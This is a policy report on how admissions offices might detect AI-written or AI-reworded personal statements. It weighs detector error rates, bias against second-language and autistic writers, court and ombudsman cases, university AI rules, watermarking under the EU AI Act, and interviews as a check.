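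Those clues would be little help with the chatbot's version of the allotment paragraph, because its details are real. The chatbot changed the wording, and Lum and colleagues' readers saw hardly any difference between ChatGPT's wording and a real applicant's.

### Suspicion and admission decisions

Readers' suspicions of AI use could lower an applicant's rating even if they never make an accusation. Isley and colleagues also had the five staff members rate each essay's quality. For each step up the suspicion scale, the quality rating was about a tenth of a point lower out of six, even after the researchers accounted for an automated measure of quality, the applicant's background and GPTZero's label. GPTZero's label made no clear difference to the rating. On this evidence, an honest applicant whose prose sounds like a chatbot's could lose marks just as an AI user would. But an essay's blandness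 may cause both the suspicion and the lower rating.

The programme's real decisions are consistent with this. In 2023 and 2024, the chance of admission was 7.7 percentage points lower for each essay that GPTZero flagged. Much of that gap reflected other differences between applicants. After adjusting for about 400 characteristics, including grades, test scores, work experience and the strength of recommendation letters, Isley and colleagues estimated a penalty of 1.5 points per essay, or 3.5 points for a typical AI user. When they also adjusted for essay quality, the estimate rose to 2.6 points per essay, because AI had tended to improve the writing and so hidden part of the penalty.

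The admissions office did not use detection software or systematically enforce its ban, so any penalty for AI use presumably came from readers' own impressions. The estimate does not prove that AI use caused the rejections, because applicants who used AI might have been weaker in some way that readers noticed but the 400 measures did not capture. The penalty was not statistically clear in 2023 alone, and there is no estimate for 2025 because the programme overhauled its admissions process after seeing the early results.

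Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern at the engineering school. Among applicants with similar grades and test scores, an estimated AI score of 0.20 was associated with 17% lower odds of admission for those who had paid the application fee and 33% lower odds for those with a fee waiver. They cannot say whether AI use caused the lower odds, and the US Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions changed how colleges chose students in the same cycle.

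Spies and colleagues found no significant link between GPTZero's score and interviews or offers. Their analysis included just 79 accepted applicants, so this is only weak evidence against a penalty. Their estimate for interviews was in the same direction as those of the other two studies, but its margin of error included both no penalty and a large one.

### Detectors tested on generated and rewritten statements

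Most tests of detectors, like those of admissions readers, have used statements that AI wrote from scratch. GPTZero and Winston AI identified all five of the ChatGPT statements that Cumbo and colleagues gave them as AI-written, but a third detector, Undetectable AI, rated one of the five as 100% human.

Goodman and colleagues also tried recurrence quantification analysis, a simpler measure of how a text repeats itself. The overall amount of repetition separated Gemini's statements from the applicants' with an AUC of 0.77, and a measure based on the longest repeated stretch reached 0.86. GPTZero's individual measures, such as how predictable or readable a text was, exceeded 0.875. Neither tool did as well as the two human readers. An AI rewrite keeps some of the applicant's wording, so it might be harder to separate on any of these measures.

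Yijun Zhao's research group at Fordham University in New York ran the closest test to the allotment applicant's case. Martinez, Weiss and colleagues, in *GPT vs. Llama2*, collected 1,552 statements of intent and 3,841 recommendation letters from applications to the university's master's programmes in computer science and data science, all from before ChatGPT. They had two language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, produce two kinds of AI version:

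- new documents, based on details from the application such as the applicant's degree subject, grades and work experience;
- revisions of the real documents, in response to the instruction "revise the following text".

They then trained separate classifiers to tell each kind from the human originals. Unlike in the study of the public policy programme, the researchers knew exactly which statements AI had reworded. They report near-perfect detection of AI-crafted letters and statements, with GPT-3.5's writing harder to detect than Llama 2's.

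This is the best evidence that a detector built for one kind of document can recognise AI editing in it. It agrees with the earlier finding that detectors trained on edited text catch far more rewriting than those built for generated text. But the classifiers' training and test texts came from the same two models and the same short instruction, whereas applicants use many models and instructions. Even repeating the same request often produced a notably different revision, so the researchers collected two revisions of each document to capture some of that variety.

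Martinez and colleagues caution that their results may not apply in other settings, and suggest treating the classifier's output as one factor alongside human judgment. Their models are also several generations old. They had AI revise whole documents, whereas an applicant may paste in only a difficult paragraph. An admissions office with old statements could test this by having current chatbots reword one paragraph in each and counting how many statements a detector flagged.

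## False accusations and who bears them

Suppose a detector flags the grammar-checked version of the allotment paragraph as AI-edited, and an AI tool did make the four corrections. Accusing the applicant of breaking the rules would be false at Caltech, which permits AI grammar checks, but could be correct at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). TUM applicants must confirm that they wrote their motivation letter and any essay without other people's help or undisclosed aids such as ChatGPT. Munich's administrative court quoted this wording in *Erfolgloser Eilantrag auf Zulassung zu einem Masterstudiengang* (VG München, 2024).

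If the aunt had rewritten the paragraph, an accusation of AI use would be false at both universities, even though her help would break TUM's rule too.

### Light polishing by AI

Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, measured how often detectors flag text that AI has barely changed. To build their test collection, APT-Eval, they had five language models polish each of 300 human texts from before chatbots were common in 11 ways. Four prompts asked for different degrees of change, from "extremely minor" to "major", and seven asked the model to change a set share of the words, from 1% to 75%. They discarded versions whose meaning had changed too much, then ran 12 detectors on the remaining texts, about 14,700 in all.

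Saha and Feizi set each detector's threshold where it best separated unedited human texts from fully AI-written ones. Most detectors then flagged between 1% and 8% of the unedited texts. GLTR, an older detector that measures how predictable each word is, flagged 7% of them. It flagged 41% after GPT-4o had made "extremely minor" changes, and 27% after GPT-4o was asked to change only 1% of the words, or five words in a 500-word statement. In their printed example, GPT-4o mostly added commas and capital letters, corrections that Caltech would allow.

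The commercial services did no better when Llama 2, a small model from 2023, made the "extremely minor" changes. ZeroGPT flagged 32% of the results, Pangram 43% and GPTZero 65%. These rates are close to worst cases. Saha and Feizi had to discard 456 of Llama 2's 1,200 attempts at the four degrees of polishing, compared with 48 of GPT-4o's, so Llama 2 often changed more than the prompt asked. Averaged over all the detectors, the flag rate for "extremely minor" polishing was 45% with Llama 2 and 25% to 32% with the other four models. An applicant who used a weaker chatbot could therefore face a higher risk of being flagged than one who asked a stronger chatbot for the same light corrections.

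Some detectors also barely distinguished light polishing from heavy polishing. One based on RoBERTa flagged 48% of texts with minor changes and 52% of those with major changes, so no threshold would let it accept proofread texts and still flag rewritten ones.

Saha and Feizi recommended training detectors on polished text. EditLens and MixDetect have since been trained this way, but EditLens still flags many texts that AI has only proofread. The nine open detectors in APT-Eval are published programs, so their results still hold for anyone running the same versions. ZeroGPT, GPTZero and Pangram are services that their makers can update, and the figures for them describe the 2025 versions.

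The problem also occurs in Arabic. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed et al., 2025) tested the commercial detector Originality.ai on Arabic articles. The detector classified 92% of the unedited human articles as human, but 12% after the models Mistral or Gemma 3 had polished them with an instruction to change a tenth of the words.

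### Editing by people

An applicant who avoids AI may still change a detector's verdict by hiring a human proofreader. *Style as a Confound*, published in August 2026, used 135,389 documents by non-native English speakers, each in its original form and in a version revised by a native-speaking editor at the company Wordvice. More than a third were admissions documents. The table gives false positive rates for five of the 13 detectors on documents from 2018 to 2022.

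| Detector | Original documents flagged | Edited documents flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Editing cut MAGE's false flags by more than half but increased Fast-DetectGPT's by about a quarter. An applicant who paid for proofreading would have been less likely to be falsely flagged by MAGE but more likely to be falsely flagged by Fast-DetectGPT, and could not have known which detector the university used. Heavier editing had larger effects. On a scale from 0 to 1, MAGE's average score fell by 0.03 for the most lightly edited fifth of documents and by 0.21 for the most heavily edited fifth.

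The directions of the changes are more trustworthy than the percentages. The researchers applied the same threshold of 0.5 to every detector, and at that threshold four of them flagged nearly every document, which no office would tolerate. The paper also gives two different figures for some of the changes. MAGE's rate, for example, falls by 9.1 points in one table and 13.0 in another. The researchers tested no commercial detectors, and one of the three researchers works for Wordvice, which sells the kind of editing they studied.

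### Second-language and autistic writers

The best-known evidence of bias dates from 2023, when Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written, as Do (2026) recounts in *AI detectors and the fairness gap*. One flagged nearly 98%, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*. The detectors made almost no mistakes on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds.

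The likely reason is that people writing in a second language tend to use a narrower range of words, which makes their text easier to predict. Liang and colleagues tested this explanation in experiments reprinted in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). False flags fell sharply when ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays and rose when it simplified the vocabulary of the American essays. A detector could therefore flag an applicant who wrote alone in plain English and miss one who used ChatGPT to sound more like a native speaker.

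Those detectors date from 2023, and later evidence is mixed. Turnitin replied that its detector treated native and non-native writers differently only on texts below its 300-word minimum, as Chambers and Kelley (2026) report in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*. A full UCAS statement is longer than that, but a single answer within it may not be. In a study cited by Do, the detector flagged none of 160 genuine student assignments, although with so few texts the actual false-positive rate could still be nearly 2%. In the study closest to admissions, Isley and colleagues found no gap for international applicants in essays from before ChatGPT. However, those applicants were applying to a competitive American master's programme and probably write better English than the average TOEFL candidate.

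The Wordvice documents are evidence against a single bias shared by all detectors. Every writer was a non-native English speaker, yet Binoculars flagged almost none of the originals while Fast-DetectGPT flagged a quarter. If unpolished second-language English caused the false flags, a native speaker's editing should have reduced them for every detector. Editing reduced them for MAGE and RADAR, but not for Fast-DetectGPT or LastDE+. An office would therefore have to test its own detector, at its own threshold, on old statements by second-language applicants.

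Autistic people have also reported false accusations, which they sometimes attribute to their formal or formulaic style. Chambers and Kelley ran a 2019 OpenAI detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. When they cut longer posts to 300 words to rule out an effect of length, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. That is about 50 extra false flags per 10,000 texts, if people wrote all the posts themselves. The detector is obsolete, and the researchers could only infer who was autistic from where people posted, so the gap in a current detector could be larger, smaller or absent.

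Chambers and Kelley also cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers reported being falsely accused of using AI for an assignment. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. The figures are self-reported and do not separate software errors from teachers' suspicions.

### Whether authorship verification would be fairer

Authorship verification compares applicants' statements with their own earlier writing, so it should not penalise people who always write plain, predictable English, or autistic applicants whose prose is always formal. It should be fairer for people who write alone in a stable style, though this is a prediction from how the methods work, not a measured result.

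The risk of false accusation would move to people whose statement differs from their earlier writing for honest reasons. Someone who has spent a year at an English-speaking school may have improved so much that their older essays no longer represent how they write. An office could not simply correct for age, because the Danish students' writing developed at different speeds. Applicants who did their schoolwork in another language may have no suitable writing to compare.

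Human help would create a less obvious unfairness. If an applicant's parents have always edited their homework and also edit the statement, the two may match. If another applicant gets help for the first time, from a free scheme like the one Fryer and colleagues studied, the statement will differ from years of unaided schoolwork. The verifier would then be more likely to flag the applicant who had received less help overall.

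The risk of false accusation may also differ greatly between individuals. *Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution* (Alipoormolabashi, Patel and Balasubramanian, 2025) tested five models that compared texts by 2,500 bloggers with the writing of 9,000 bloggers and ranked the most likely authors. If the rankings were random, each blogger would appear in the top ten about three times. With one model, LUAR, 96 bloggers appeared more than 15 times each, which would almost never happen by chance, and the blogger who appeared most often did so about 30 times. Bloggers whose embeddings were close to the group average were at greater risk, even though LUAR was highly accurate at finding the true author.

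Such errors credit a person with someone else's text. In admissions, they would let a ghostwritten statement through rather than accuse an honest applicant. But they show that a single error rate can hide the fact that some people face ten times the usual risk, and wrongful rejections could be spread just as unevenly. Alipoormolabashi and colleagues did not examine whether the people at higher risk shared a first language, a disability or any other trait.

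### What the accused could show

In 2023, software marked 45% of a TUM master's applicant's essay as very probably AI-generated. Two examiners then judged the essay too well structured, concise and free of errors for someone with a bachelor's degree. TUM also compared it with the applicant's May 2022 essay for the same programme, which had a much simpler vocabulary and was repetitive. TUM excluded the applicant, who asked the Munich administrative court for provisional admission.

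The applicant had excellent grades and had spent five months at an American university, but that stay ended before either essay was written, and the applicant did not explain the change. The court refused the request in *Kein Zugang zu Masterstudium* (VG München, 2023). It held that the essay's unusual features pointed to unauthorised help unless the applicant could show that another explanation was a serious possibility. It did not decide how reliable the software was, because the examiners had relied on their own reading.

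The applicant's 2022 essay was an unusually good text for comparison because it was the same kind of writing and predated ChatGPT. But that first application had failed, which gave the applicant a reason to work harder on the second. TUM's rule banned all outside help, so the university did not have to tell a chatbot from a human editor, but it still had to rule out honest improvement. The ruling includes no figure for how often examiners mistake improvement for cheating.

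In the 2024 case, the software had marked 71% of another TUM applicant's essay, and the examiners thought AI had written only parts of it. Their main evidence was that the marked passages were fluent, while the unmarked ones contained slips such as "united Kingdom". The applicant objected that the software treats mistakes as a sign of human writing, so passages with mistakes would tend to go unmarked. The court was not persuaded, and noted that the applicant had produced no earlier file versions or records of research.

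Uneven polish counted against the second applicant, even though consistent polish had counted against the first. The examiners in the second case knew which passages the software had marked, so, like the cusum analysts, they risked finding the join they expected. They told the court that in nearly all cases where the software scored an essay above 30%, their own review had found AI use likely. That measures how often they agreed with the software, not how often either was right. Both rulings were provisional, based on what the court thought likely.

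Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, had more success. In November 2024 he submitted a history essay after getting help from a tutor in the university's support programme. Turnitin gave it an AI score of 100%. Newby denied using AI and cited two other detectors that had rated the essay as human-written. According to Newsday, Adelphi defended Turnitin as reliable and told the court that the professor had also drawn on ten years of grading and on the essay's content.

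Adelphi ordered Newby to attend a plagiarism workshop. The professor then emailed Newby to recommend an appeal and said it was surprising that the system had presumed Newby responsible by default. The official who had issued the finding also rejected the appeal. In January 2026 a judge annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record (*Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Supreme Court, Nassau County, 2026). The judge considered that the professor's email had undermined the accusation, and that Adelphi had denied Newby an adviser and a meaningful appeal and had ignored the contrary detector results. She did not decide whether Newby had used AI.

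In England and Wales, students can take such disputes to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). In one case summarised in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* series, a university compared another autistic student's suspect essay with the student's other work and gave it a mark of zero. The student had notes and plans, and could point to an earlier essay that the software had flagged but the university had cleared. The OIA upheld the complaint, partly because the university had not shared all the work it used for the comparison, so the student could not explain the differences. The university then reconsidered the case and found no misconduct.

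Another case in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* series (2025) shows how human help and AI use can be confused. A university reported that an international student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the transcript showed that the student had admitted only to searching Google for synonyms. The OIA criticised the AI finding and noted that the university had not considered whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native speakers. But it accepted a separate finding that another person had given more help than the proofreading policy allowed. A comparison with the student's earlier work might have picked up that help, and a panel already looking for AI could easily have mistaken it for AI use.

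### Why reported cases cannot give an error rate

Reported disputes do not show how many innocent people were checked with a method or how many of them were flagged, and they often leave open whether the accused was innocent. Courts mostly ask whether a university followed its rules and had adequate grounds. Newby won without a ruling on AI use. Haishan Yang, a doctoral student whom the University of Minnesota expelled over an exam, lost on appeal in February 2026. Brown (2026) reports in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* that the hearing panel had trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI writing and had not relied on detection software. The appeal court found substantial evidence for the panel's conclusion but did not test how often such graders are wrong.

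The OIA receives few complaints about AI, according to its *Casework note*, although universities say that such cases are increasing. The OIA suggests that students may not complain when the penalty is light. *Communication Strategies in AI Related Plagiarism Cases*, by Ziyanak and Abrams, reports that only one of 149 students' cases at an American university between April 2023 and October 2025 involved a denial. A count of disputes would have missed the other 148. Those 148 cases do not prove that the detector was nearly always right, however, since a student may accept an accusation to get a milder penalty.

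Rejected applicants are even less likely to appear in the records. A student who receives a zero knows something has happened and can ask for the evidence, but an applicant marked down because a reader privately suspected AI use might receive only an ordinary rejection, with nothing to dispute.

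## What rules on AI use and provenance can rest on this evidence

Universities and application services already have rules on AI help, and most of them depend on what applicants declare about themselves.

Common App applicants certify that everything they submit is "my own work, factually true, and honestly presented". Common App records the signature and date and sends them to each college. The affirmation doesn't list which kinds of AI help are allowed, but Common App's separate definition of fraud covers AI output. One college's finding of fraud can reach every other college on the applicant's list, according to *Common App AI Policy Decoded* by GradPilot, which sells services to applicants.

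UCAS also requires a declaration, and it runs software that looks for similarities between statements. If the software finds any, UCAS may notify the universities concerned. The software can catch copying, and perhaps stock openings such as "From a young age, I have been fascinated by", which UCAS gives as an example of bland ChatGPT prose. It would probably miss the chatbot's version of the allotment paragraph, because no other applicant is likely to have written about that flood.

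AMCAS, the US medical school application service run by the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), allows more AI use. The AAMC's *Certification Statements* let applicants use AI for "brainstorming, proofreading, or editing" but require them to certify that the final text is a true reflection of their own work. "Editing" could mean four grammar corrections or a complete rewording.

AMCAS also has the most detailed procedure for establishing a breach, set out in the AAMC's *Policies and Procedures for Investigating Reported or Suspected Violations*. Once the AAMC thinks a violation has occurred, it tells the applicant what it is investigating and invites a response. It dismisses the case if the applicant provides evidence that there was no violation. Otherwise it drafts a report, which the applicant can correct or take to arbitration. It sends the final version to every medical school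 the applicant applies to, whether in that cycle or later.

That procedure suits a forged transcript, which the issuing college can check. An applicant accused of AI rewriting would have to prove that it did not happen. The arbitrator would not decide whether the rewriting happened, only whether the AAMC acted reasonably and in good faith.

Universities' policies on AI differ widely, as those of Caltech and the University of Pennsylvania show. Caltech also bars applicants from relying on AI to outline or draft an essay. It suggests they ask whether it would be ethical for a trusted adult to do the same task. Applicants must review these guidelines before submitting their supplemental essays.

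Penn published its guidance for the 2026–27 cycle in August, as The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn Admissions releases AI guidelines for undergraduate application cycle* (2026) reported. Penn Admissions' *Integrity and AI Use in the Admissions Process* allows applicants to use AI for organising thoughts and checking grammar, but not for generating responses. Its test is whether applicants could explain in conversation how they arrived at what they wrote. The allotment applicant could pass this test even with the chatbot's version, because the memories are real. Neither university describes how it would establish that an applicant had broken its rules.

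Two other rules are stricter about wording. Swarthmore's *Admissions Guidance on Usage of Artificial Intelligence* prohibits using AI to change the tone of an essay, or asking AI or a person to rewrite a significant part of it. According to GradPilot's *CASPA AI Certification Decoded*, applicants to US physician assistant programmes who use the CASPA service certify that no person or AI wrote any passage "in whole or part".

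Here is how these rules seem to apply to the two edited versions of the allotment paragraph:

| Rule | Grammar-checked version | Chatbot's version |
|---|---|---|
| Common App | Probably allowed | Arguable |
| UCAS | Allowed | Arguable |
| AMCAS | Allowed | Arguable |
| Penn | Allowed | Arguable |
| Caltech | Allowed | Barred |
| Swarthmore | Allowed | Barred |
| CASPA | Arguable | Barred |

Many institutions have no AI rule of their own. Of the 72 medical schools in GradPilot's *Medical School AI Policies*, 27 have an explicit policy and the other 45 defer to the AMCAS certification. In a separate collection of 174 policies, GradPilot found 14 colleges that add their own AI attestation to Common App's. GradPilot chose which institutions to track, so these shares may not hold for universities in general.

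### Bans and screening

Requiring applicants to sign a statement that rules out AI use achieves little by itself. In 2025, most applicants to the public policy programme that Isley and colleagues studied submitted an essay that GPTZero labelled as AI-written, although all had signed such a statement.

Screening would add some evidence about the text, but it would also wrongly flag some unaided statements. GPTZero's high-confidence "AI" label would wrongly flag 700 to 2,100 of 700,000 unaided statements at the rates Isley and colleagues found on single essays from before ChatGPT. An office looking for partial rewrites would also need to use the "mixed" label, which would raise the number of false flags to between 4,200 and 7,000.

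The evidence therefore supports a ban on wholesale AI writing more than a ban on any AI wording. Notre Dame has the first kind of ban, on content "generated, drafted, or substantially written" by AI. Even under such a ban, a flag can't show who used the AI. The AAMC reports that Thalamus, which makes software that residency programmes use to review applications, does not try to determine whether AI wrote an essay, because of the risk of bias.

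CASPA's stricter rule, like TUM's, has one advantage for authorship verification. It bans other people's writing as well as AI's, so an examiner wouldn't have to determine whether another person or an AI wrote the text.

Screening also affects honest applicants whom it never flags. Anderson (2026), in *AI Literacy and the New Admissions Disadvantage*, describes teaching writing to first-generation, low-income applicants who want to learn how chatbots write so they can avoid sounding like one. Colleges don't usually disclose how their detection works, so these applicants must guess what to avoid. But an applicant who rewords the chatbot's version by hand may well escape detection.

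### Disclosure and permitted editing

Swarthmore requires applicants to acknowledge or cite any AI-generated content. Cardiff University's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Admissions Process* has a similar rule for research proposals. A disclosure shows only what the applicant was willing to report. Requiring one makes the offence clearer, because a false answer to a direct question is easier to condemn than a misjudgment about how much editing is too much. The admissions office still has to show that the answer was false.

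Asking applicants to disclose AI use disadvantages those who answer truthfully. Readers at the public policy programme gave lower marks to essays they suspected were AI-written, and a disclosure would confirm that suspicion. A yes-or-no question also groups an applicant who used AI to correct four errors with one who submitted a chatbot's essay.

An office could reduce both problems by asking about specific tasks, such as correcting grammar, rewording, translating and drafting, and by withholding the answers from readers until they have made their decisions. Brown University does something similar with criminal history, withholding applicants' answers until it has selected a pool of students to admit. But an applicant who lies still gains an advantage, so disclosure works best when most of the uses it covers are permitted and applicants have little reason to lie.

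Permitting some editing gives more people a reason to be honest, and it spares applicants from misconduct findings for minor corrections such as punctuation. It also lets them benefit from AI's help with language. Isley and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, essays improved most in grammar, style and clarity, and international applicants gained more than domestic ones. A rule like Caltech's, which bars AI translation, denies part of that benefit to people who think in another language.

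These limits are hard to enforce because neither EditLens nor MixDetect can reliably show whether an applicant used AI only to correct grammar. Limits that name specific tasks are still easier to follow than a ban on "substantive" output. Swarthmore also applies several of its limits to human helpers, which makes sense because style evidence rarely distinguishes their help from AI's.

Differing limits on AI use also create unfairness. Anderson points out that an applicant to five colleges may face five policies, and that students at underfunded schools may never have been taught what AI use is acceptable. Anderson cites a December 2025 College Board study, which found that private schools were more than twice as likely as public schools both to permit generative AI and to have policies on it.

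### Records of the writing process

A word processor's version history can show when sentences appeared and how they changed. Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, argues that universities should treat such records as part of the assessment. An essay written over six weeks leaves a record of confused drafts and rebuilt arguments, whereas a generated essay leaves a single paste. Goldbach's company, Mentafy, sells technology for examining the writing process.

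A document's version history is better evidence of AI rewriting than a style comparison, because it can contain the applicant's own draft. If the history shows "which was lower then I expected" on Monday and "a markedly lower pH than anticipated" added in one block on Tuesday, someone or something reworded the paragraph, but the history wouldn't show whether it was a chatbot or a relative.

An applicant can read a chatbot's version on a phone and type it in slowly with a few false starts, and software could do the same. Goldbach is therefore too confident in claiming that a paraphrasing tool cannot fake a history of thought.

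A missing record proves even less, because some people draft on paper or on a shared computer, and some delete old files. The AAMC's *Personal Comments Essay* advises applicants to type directly into the application form, or to draft in a plain-text program such as Microsoft Notepad and paste the result. Notepad keeps no version history, so an applicant who followed this advice could have nothing to show an investigator. Requiring records would also expose private material, since early drafts of a personal statement may mention an illness or a family quarrel that the applicant chose to leave out.

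Voluntary records are easier to defend. An office could tell applicants before they start writing that keeping drafts may help them if their authorship is questioned, and treat missing drafts as neutral. Drafts might have helped the applicant in the second Munich case.

### Supervised writing

A supervised sample would give authorship verification a text that is certainly the applicant's, though a timed piece is a different kind of writing from a personal statement. To measure how often the comparison rejected honest applicants, the office would also need unaided personal statements from people who had written supervised samples. It would have to supervise the writing of those statements too, to be sure they were unaided.

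If the office has to arrange a supervised writing sample anyway, it could use that sample to judge how well applicants write without AI. It could then read the personal statement only for motive and experience, and a chatbot's rewording would matter much less.

This would be expensive, particularly for a service with over 700,000 applicants a year, and it would burden some applicants more than others. Goldbach objects that oral exams favour quick thinkers and penalise those who think slowly but write well. Timed writing has much the same fault, and it adds difficulties for some disabled applicants and for those writing in a second language. Applicants could memorise a coached answer if they could predict the question. Remote supervision would also have to ensure that applicants had no second device or helper in the room. A programme for which unaided writing is essential might accept these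 drawbacks, but they are harder to justify for a chemistry degree.

### Marking at the source

AI companies could instead mark text when their systems produce it. A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a chatbot's choice of words. In a scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published in 2023, the program uses the previous word and a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, then makes the green ones slightly more likely. The division changes with every word, so a reader notices nothing. Someone with the key can count the green words. If the two lists are the same size, about half the words in an unmarked text will be green by chance, and the test is:

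> score = (green words − half of all words) ÷ (½ × √all words)

Suppose 70% of a chatbot's words are green, and an applicant submits a 500-word statement with five paragraphs of equal length.

| What the chatbot reworded | What the office tests | Score | Unmarked texts that score as high |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Everything | Whole statement | 8.9 | Practically none |
| One paragraph | Whole statement | 1.8 | About 1 in 27 |
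| One paragraph | That paragraph | 4.0 | About 1 in 30,000 |
| One paragraph, after which the applicant replaced a third of its words | That paragraph | 1.8 | About 1 in 27 |

The last row shows why watermarks survive light editing but not thorough editing. Changing a word also disturbs the test for the next word, so replacing a third of the words destroys the pattern in more than half of all the words. Google watermarks text from its Gemini chatbot with a system called SynthID, and acknowledges that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly weaken the watermark.

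A watermark has two advantages over the methods in earlier sections. Its false positive rate follows from the design and hardly depends on how the applicant writes, so formal or simple English should not count against anyone. It should also be faint in proofread text, because a chatbot that copies the applicant's sentences has few words to choose. But the absence of a watermark shows almost nothing about whether an applicant used AI, because the applicant can use a model that adds no watermark or have a second chatbot reword the first one's output. The office would also need access to a detector for each company's system.

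Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. The requirement does not apply to the extent that a system performs "an assistive function for standard editing" or does not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning.

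The grammar checker's version of the allotment paragraph clearly falls within that exemption. The chatbot's version is harder to classify because it replaces most of the words but keeps nearly all the meaning. If providers treat such rewording as standard editing, the law will not lead them to mark the texts that an admissions office most wants to identify.

Article 50 lets providers use marks other than watermarks, such as metadata attached to a file, but those would be no use to a medical school because AMCAS delivers essays as plain text. The article also doesn't require applicants to label their statements, because its disclosure duty for text applies to material published to inform the public on matters of public interest.

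### What courts do about witness statements

English civil courts have a stronger reason than universities to care about wording, because a witness statement is evidence. Court rules require the statement to be in the witness's own words if practicable. In 2026, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, consulted on AI in court documents. It proposed that lawyers declare they had not used AI to generate the content of trial witness statements, including by strengthening, diluting or rephrasing the evidence. Spell-checking and transcription would remain acceptable.

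In the allotment paragraph, the applicant wrote that the pH was "lower then I expected", and the chatbot changed this to "markedly lower". In a lawsuit about the flood, the word "markedly" could affect how much money is awarded, even though the witness never said it. In a personal statement it is a small exaggeration, but the applicant has still certified the text as true.

The Council's proposal relies on cross-examination of the witness and on a lawyer who can face professional penalties for a false declaration, rather than on detecting AI from style. Admissions offices have neither. They could borrow the proposal's distinction between correcting a text and rephrasing it, which is clearer than most admissions rules, but they would have to take the word of a 17-year-old applicant with a strong interest in being admitted.

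### Verification as a reason to talk

An admissions office could use authorship verification only to decide which applicants to talk to. In the first worked example, a method flagged 160 of 1,000 statements, 40 of them wrongly. A 15-minute conversation about each flagged statement would take staff 40 hours in total, and an honest applicant would lose those 15 minutes rather than a place. The applicant could mention a tutor, a year abroad or a free writing scheme, which staff could not learn about from the score.

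Universities already question enrolled students in this way. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026) reviewed misconduct procedures at 140 universities and found that they increasingly rely on declarations, oral examinations and admissions of misconduct, with fewer safeguards than student unions might expect.

An interview is good at exposing invented or bought content but much worse at exposing rewording. The allotment applicant can discuss the flood and the pH test at length, whichever version they submitted. Unless they volunteer that a chatbot reworded the paragraph, the interviewer will learn that the story is true but little about who chose the words. Nervous applicants, and those less fluent in spoken English, may also give halting answers about statements they wrote alone.

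The main objection is that staff cannot easily forget a flag. An interviewer who knows that software has questioned a statement may mistake an ordinary pause for evasion. Even if the applicant gives a good account, a reader choosing between two similar candidates may still prefer the one without a flag.

Better procedures can limit this. Each year, Brown checks a few credentials for a random sample of admitted students who plan to enrol, and tells them that selection implies no suspicion. An office could mix the 160 flagged applicants with 160 chosen at random from the rest, without telling interviewers who had been flagged. It could also hold the conversations after making provisional offers, so that a flag could not affect the ranking. Fewer people would then need interviews, but they would have more to lose.

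These precautions require one group of staff to hold the scores and another to choose the students. In a small department, the same two or three people may do both jobs. If an office cannot keep the scores from the people who choose, it would do better not to run the comparison.
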